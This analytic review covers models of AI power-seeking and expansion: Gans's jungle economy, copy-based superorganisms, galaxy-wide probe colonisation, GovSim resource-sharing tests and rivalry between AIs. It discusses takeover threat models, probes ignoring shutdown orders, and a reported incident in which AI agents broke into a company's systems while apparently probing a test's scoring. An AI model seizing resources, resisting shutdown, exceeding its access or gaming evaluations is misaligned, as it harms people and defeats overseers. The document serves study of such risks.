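The economist Joshua Gans built a model in which an AI has to pay for the power to take things. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle economy", where anyone can seize everything that weaker people own. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and f(s) describes how much the people at strength s own. An AI begins with no strength and no resources. Reaching strength s costs it c(s), but it can then take the resources of everyone weaker. If it reaches strength y, it is left with:

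∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI should continue as long as the people it is about to overtake own more resources than the extra strength requires. Suppose resources are spread evenly and total 1, so that f(s) = 1, and let c(s) = ks²/2. At strength s, adding strength then uses resources at a rate of ks, so the AI should stop when ks reaches 1, at s = 1/k. If k is less than 1, it takes everything before reaching that point. The values of k in the table are invented.

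| k | Strength reached, and share taken | Spent on power | Kept | Kept if it took everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An AI with k = 2 levels off at half, although it could go further. With the same goal but k = 0.8, it takes everything, because power is easy enough to gain.

This calculation leaves out whether the AI could defend what it had taken. Under the rules of the jungle, anyone stronger than the AI could rob it once it stopped. With k = 1.25, it would keep 0.4 by stopping at 0.8, but only if the strongest fifth of the population left it alone. If it expected them to attack, it would do better to continue until it was the strongest of all, keeping 0.375. For any k below 2, an AI that would otherwise have stopped partway could take everything because it feared a counterattack. At k = 2 or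 above, an AI with the same fear would have no reason to start.

The result also depends on how resources are distributed. Suppose people own resources in proportion to their strength, so that f(s) = 2s. The AI then keeps (1 − k/2)y². If k is below 2, each conquest makes the next one more profitable, so the AI takes everything rather than stopping partway. If k is above 2, it takes nothing.

Gans makes some other assumptions that help the AI. People can't form coalitions against it, using power takes no resources once the AI has it, and c(0) = 0, so the AI can rob the weakest person for free. This last assumption matters because the AI has to draw on what it has already taken for each increase in strength. If even the smallest increase had a fixed cost, an AI with nothing could not begin until it had earned or borrowed enough to cover it.

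### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Gans also argues that an AI might refuse to seek power even when power is easy to gain. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would therefore have to switch on a helper that was stronger than itself and had a different goal. The helper would use all the resources it could get, including the paperclip maker's, to become more powerful. The paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the helper switched off.

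A paperclip-making AI that avoided building a power-seeking helper could still employ a research AI, which would have no power to seize anything and would have the same reason not to build such a helper. If Gans is right, the paperclip maker would get resources only through voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off for its existence. He adds that such an AI might gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them.

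The assumption that self-improvement requires a separate AI is doubtful. Gans says that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. An AI might also buy more computers and run more copies of itself. By Gans's definition, a control problem arises only if the separate AI has different interests, so a copy with the same interests would not pose one.

Gans thinks an AI could not avoid the problem by giving the helper the goal of collecting resources for it, because the helper could never be sure that its job was finished. It would stay switched on and keep gathering power in case it needed more. This is much like Bostrom's argument about the 32 paperclips, and it has the same weakness. A helper that weighed the benefit of continuing against the effort might stop at a reasonable point.

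The assumption that only a specialist can gain power is also too strong. A research AI that invented a cheaper source of energy could make its owner rich, and the owner could use the money to gain influence. Research on new materials might produce a better weapon even if nobody had asked for one.

Even if both assumptions hold, the paperclip maker might take the risk. Gans compares a guaranteed positive number of paperclips without the helper with none if the AI switches the helper on. Suppose instead that a loyal helper would increase output tenfold and a disloyal one would reduce it to zero. An AI that cared only about the expected number of paperclips should then switch the helper on if its chance of being loyal was above 10%. A less capable AI might also fail to foresee the danger. Gans doesn't claim to have ruled out a catastrophe, and presents the paper as a set of conditions that would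 give some reassurance if they were true.

### Copies that share a goal

If an AI can rely on its copies, it may avoid much of the control loss that limits firms. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred people form 4,950. If all the workers were AIs with the same aims as the chief executive, nobody would need to watch for cheating, bargain over information or protect a department's budget. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy. Some governments might therefore put all their country's productive resources under one AI to compete with other countries.

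The savings Dai describes come from removing conflicts of interest, but copies with identical aims can still lack each other's information. A copy managing a port doesn't know what a copy in a factory has just learned until they communicate, and someone still has to decide which reports matter. In the earlier example of control loss, each hand-over preserved 90% of the leader's intentions, so 59% survived five hand-overs. If copies raised the rate per hand-over to 99%, about 95% would survive. The organisation could then be much larger, but its size would still be limited.

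Copies also share weaknesses. If ten independent inspectors each miss a fault one time in ten, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases, but ten copies with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in ten. A rival that learned how to deceive one copy could deceive the rest, so an AI made of copies might lose many positions at once where a human organisation would lose one.

Copies may also begin to disagree as they learn different things. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests a way to prevent this in emulations, which are software models of human brains. The method would also work for other copyable minds. An organisation tests one copy's loyalty thoroughly, saves its state, and runs as many copies from that state as it needs. It deletes each copy after a short time, before its aims can change, and starts a fresh one. Shulman uses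 "superorganism" for a group whose members accept such deletion for the sake of their shared aims, and thinks competition would favour such groups.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a group that keeps deleting its members loses what they have learned. If a copy needs two hours to learn a job and then works for eight more before deletion, it spends a fifth of its time on training. Shulman suggests saving a new state after the training, but an organisation with a thousand kinds of job would then need a thousand saved states, each with different experience. Hanson doubts that anyone could merge what they had learned back into one mind. He also thinks it may be hard to separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Error-correcting codes can keep a stored file from changing, but they can't ensure that a mind will still interpret its goals the same way after years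 of different work.

Hanson adds that good coordination takes more than shared values, and that people already get much of its benefit through contracts, property and trade. Species and human organisations tend to enforce loyalty much better in small groups. He therefore expects emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason for one to cover the world. His historical evidence is weaker for AI systems than for emulations, because no family or firm could make exact copies of its most loyal member. His point about learning applies to both, since any AI that improves through experience has to choose between keeping its copies alike and letting each become good at its own job.

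### Expansion into space

Land on Earth has owners who may resist, but most of space is probably empty, so an AI could expand there without garrisons. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that expanding would take little energy compared with what an AI could reach. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and generators around the sun. The work speeds up as each new mirror adds energy, and it takes about 31 years in total. The machines then launch two probes towards each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself from local materials. All the launches would use as much energy as the sun puts out in about six hours.

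These figures depend heavily on the 30-gram device. Armstrong and Sandberg base its size on living things, noting that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne device, based on a 1980 engineering study. This would raise the launch time from six hours to about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy. They think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to send probes beyond the nearest galaxies.

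A slower programme within our own galaxy would need less energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day.

But launching a probe is only worthwhile if its owner values what the probe will do. Some probes could travel so far that nothing they found would ever help the AI that sent them. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how far away a new colony can be and still signal home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light from a sufficiently distant colony would never arrive. If a civilisation expands at a speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of its final volume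 that can send even one signal home is:

1/(1 + v)³

The share of the volume that is close enough is about 75% at a tenth of the speed of light, 30% at half the speed of light, and 12.5% near the speed of light. If colonies had to send goods home at the same speed the colonists travelled out, and loaded them on arrival, the share would be 12.5% at any speed.

Bostrom argued that an AI concerned only with its home planet might still expand indefinitely. Olson replies that colonies too far away to signal home would be useless to such an AI, and since expansion always takes some resources, it would stop at that distance. An AI that valued paperclips wherever they were would not have this reason to stop.

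An AI would lose control of its colonies long before it lost contact with them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that European powers often had to send expensive military forces to keep control of distant colonies. It concludes that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. An AI might last much longer than a person, so its control would depend instead on how much a colony can change before an order arrives. A colony 50 light-years away that reported a problem would wait a century for a reply.

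Ivliev expects a cautious AI to prevent probes from copying themselves without limit, and assumes that whoever launches them can still shut each one down. That assumption seems optimistic for probes many light-years away, since a probe that has changed its aims may ignore a shutdown order. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's warning that a self-copying probe might "go into business for itself", and another writer's suggestion that probes might come to prey on each other.

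Earlier writers imagined colonists moving from star to star over many generations, with some change each time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, the first launch aims at every galaxy directly, and each probe that arrives launches others to nearby stars, so only two or three rounds of copying separate the furthest colony from its origin. This leaves few chances for copying errors, but a colony could still change its goals during the billion years after it arrives.

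Changing aims might not slow the expansion. Olson notes that it would continue if each colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy. The original AI would then control only a small part of the very large expansion it had started.

An advanced AI might prefer to stay at home. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading, with a "city-state", which makes better use of what it has near home. He argues that beyond some size, slow and noisy communication makes a civilisation less efficient. A civilisation also has large energy reserves at home, because nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a burnt-out star could provide at least ten times as much. Ćirković thinks most motives for expansion come from biology and would disappear in a civilisation of machines.

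The argument about efficiency is a good reason not to run one tightly linked mind across several stars. The argument about motives is weaker, because resources can be useful to a machine that has no urge to reproduce. Armstrong and Sandberg add that launching takes so few resources that a small group could do it even if everyone else preferred to stay at home.

### Using up resources

An AI that runs short of one resource can learn to use another. In Gans's model, it invests in technology until investing one more unit would yield only one more unit of usable material. Suppose that investing θ units makes 20√θ units usable. The AI does best by investing 100 units, which yields 200, for a net gain of 100. Investing 144 would yield 240, for a net gain of only 96. Depletion therefore means that the AI must use more resources to obtain material, but it stops expansion only when new methods no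 longer yield as much as they use.

Agents that share a renewable resource can exhaust it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested this with a simulation called GovSim, in which five AI agents based on language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to that limit. Together, the agents can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if they try to catch 60 a month, they will empty the lake in the third month. With most of the models tested, the agents usually exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it for a full year in fewer than 54% of its runs.

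Curvo and colleagues repeated the main GovSim tests in 2025 and again found that large models could share sustainably, while smaller ones failed unless prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models decide how much to pay into a common fund, some models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary ones.

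These were short games played by models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are weak evidence of what a current system would do with real resources. They are also poor evidence of a drive to expand, because an agent can overfish through bad arithmetic or because it expects the others to. A single AI that owned the whole lake would have no reason to empty it. Agents with shared goals would have no incentive to overfish before the others did, but competition would strengthen that incentive. Shulman, drawing on earlier work by Hanson, describes space colonists who use nearly everything they find to reach the next place before their rivals.

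Haqq-Misra and Baum proposed that unsustainable growth explains why astronomers have found no interstellar empires. As *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) summarises their idea, a large expansion takes too many resources to sustain, so advanced civilisations stay compact or grow very slowly. This is possible, but the failure to find such empires is weak evidence for it, because astronomers would also find none if no other civilisations existed.

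### Rivals of similar strength

People may react to an AI's actions even if it isn't trying to expand. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test was scoring them, not to gain resources, but OpenAI still paused some of its training and tightened its controls after the break-in.

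Whether such reactions can stop an AI depends on how its abilities compare with people's ability to restrain it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this difference the capability–control gap. They point out that control can still be adequate as the gap widens, if existing safeguards have a margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be dangerous.

An AI that expands among equals risks being outmatched by an alliance. Suppose five AIs have 20 units of strength each, and one of them spends 8 units to conquer another and gains its 20. It now has 32, but the remaining three have 60 between them. If they unite, it has expanded too far. If they hesitate and it conquers a second rival at the same cost, it will have 44 against their 40. If it had started with 60 units against four rivals with 10 each, even an alliance of all four could not have matched it.

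An AI may not stay equal to its rivals for long. Shulman mentions that an economy of emulations could double in size every few weeks. If one of five equal rivals doubled in strength every three weeks and the others every six, it would match the other four combined after twelve weeks. States often take longer than that to negotiate an alliance.

Copies could also make agreements between rivals easier to enforce. Shulman imagines inspection teams with a member from each side. The organisers would regularly restore the inspectors' software to a saved state, so the inspectors could report a violation but could not carry home any other secrets they had seen. Rivals of similar strength could then limit dangerous weapons without trusting each other. But he also warns that a superorganism might accept losing 90% of its members in a war if it could replace them afterwards, so a threat that would deter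 a human government might not deter it.

In space, an AI might have to stop where another civilisation's territory began. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that a civilisation able to see another expanding in the distance would almost always face some limit on its own expansion. Faster travel helps a latecomer only up to a point, beyond which it helps the earlier civilisation more because that civilisation has already started. With two such neighbours in different parts of the sky, a latecomer might meet a border in every direction.

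### An AI without equals

If one AI far outclassed everyone else, it would have little need for guards on Earth and no alliance to fear. Gans's model then gives its simplest result, in which the AI takes everything as long as it has a use for one more unit. Its goal, the extra effort of using poorer materials, and the time it took to send messages and receive anything in return could still limit it, usually by making its expansion level off. It could lose control of distant territory without losing anything closer to home.

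An AI's most likely source of new rivals would be its own colonies. A distant copy could have the resources of a whole galaxy and billions of years to develop different aims. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send probes everywhere just to police the universe and stop dissenters from escaping. An AI that did the same would be expanding to protect itself, like a conqueror who takes one more province to secure the last, but each probe would be another copy that it had to trust.
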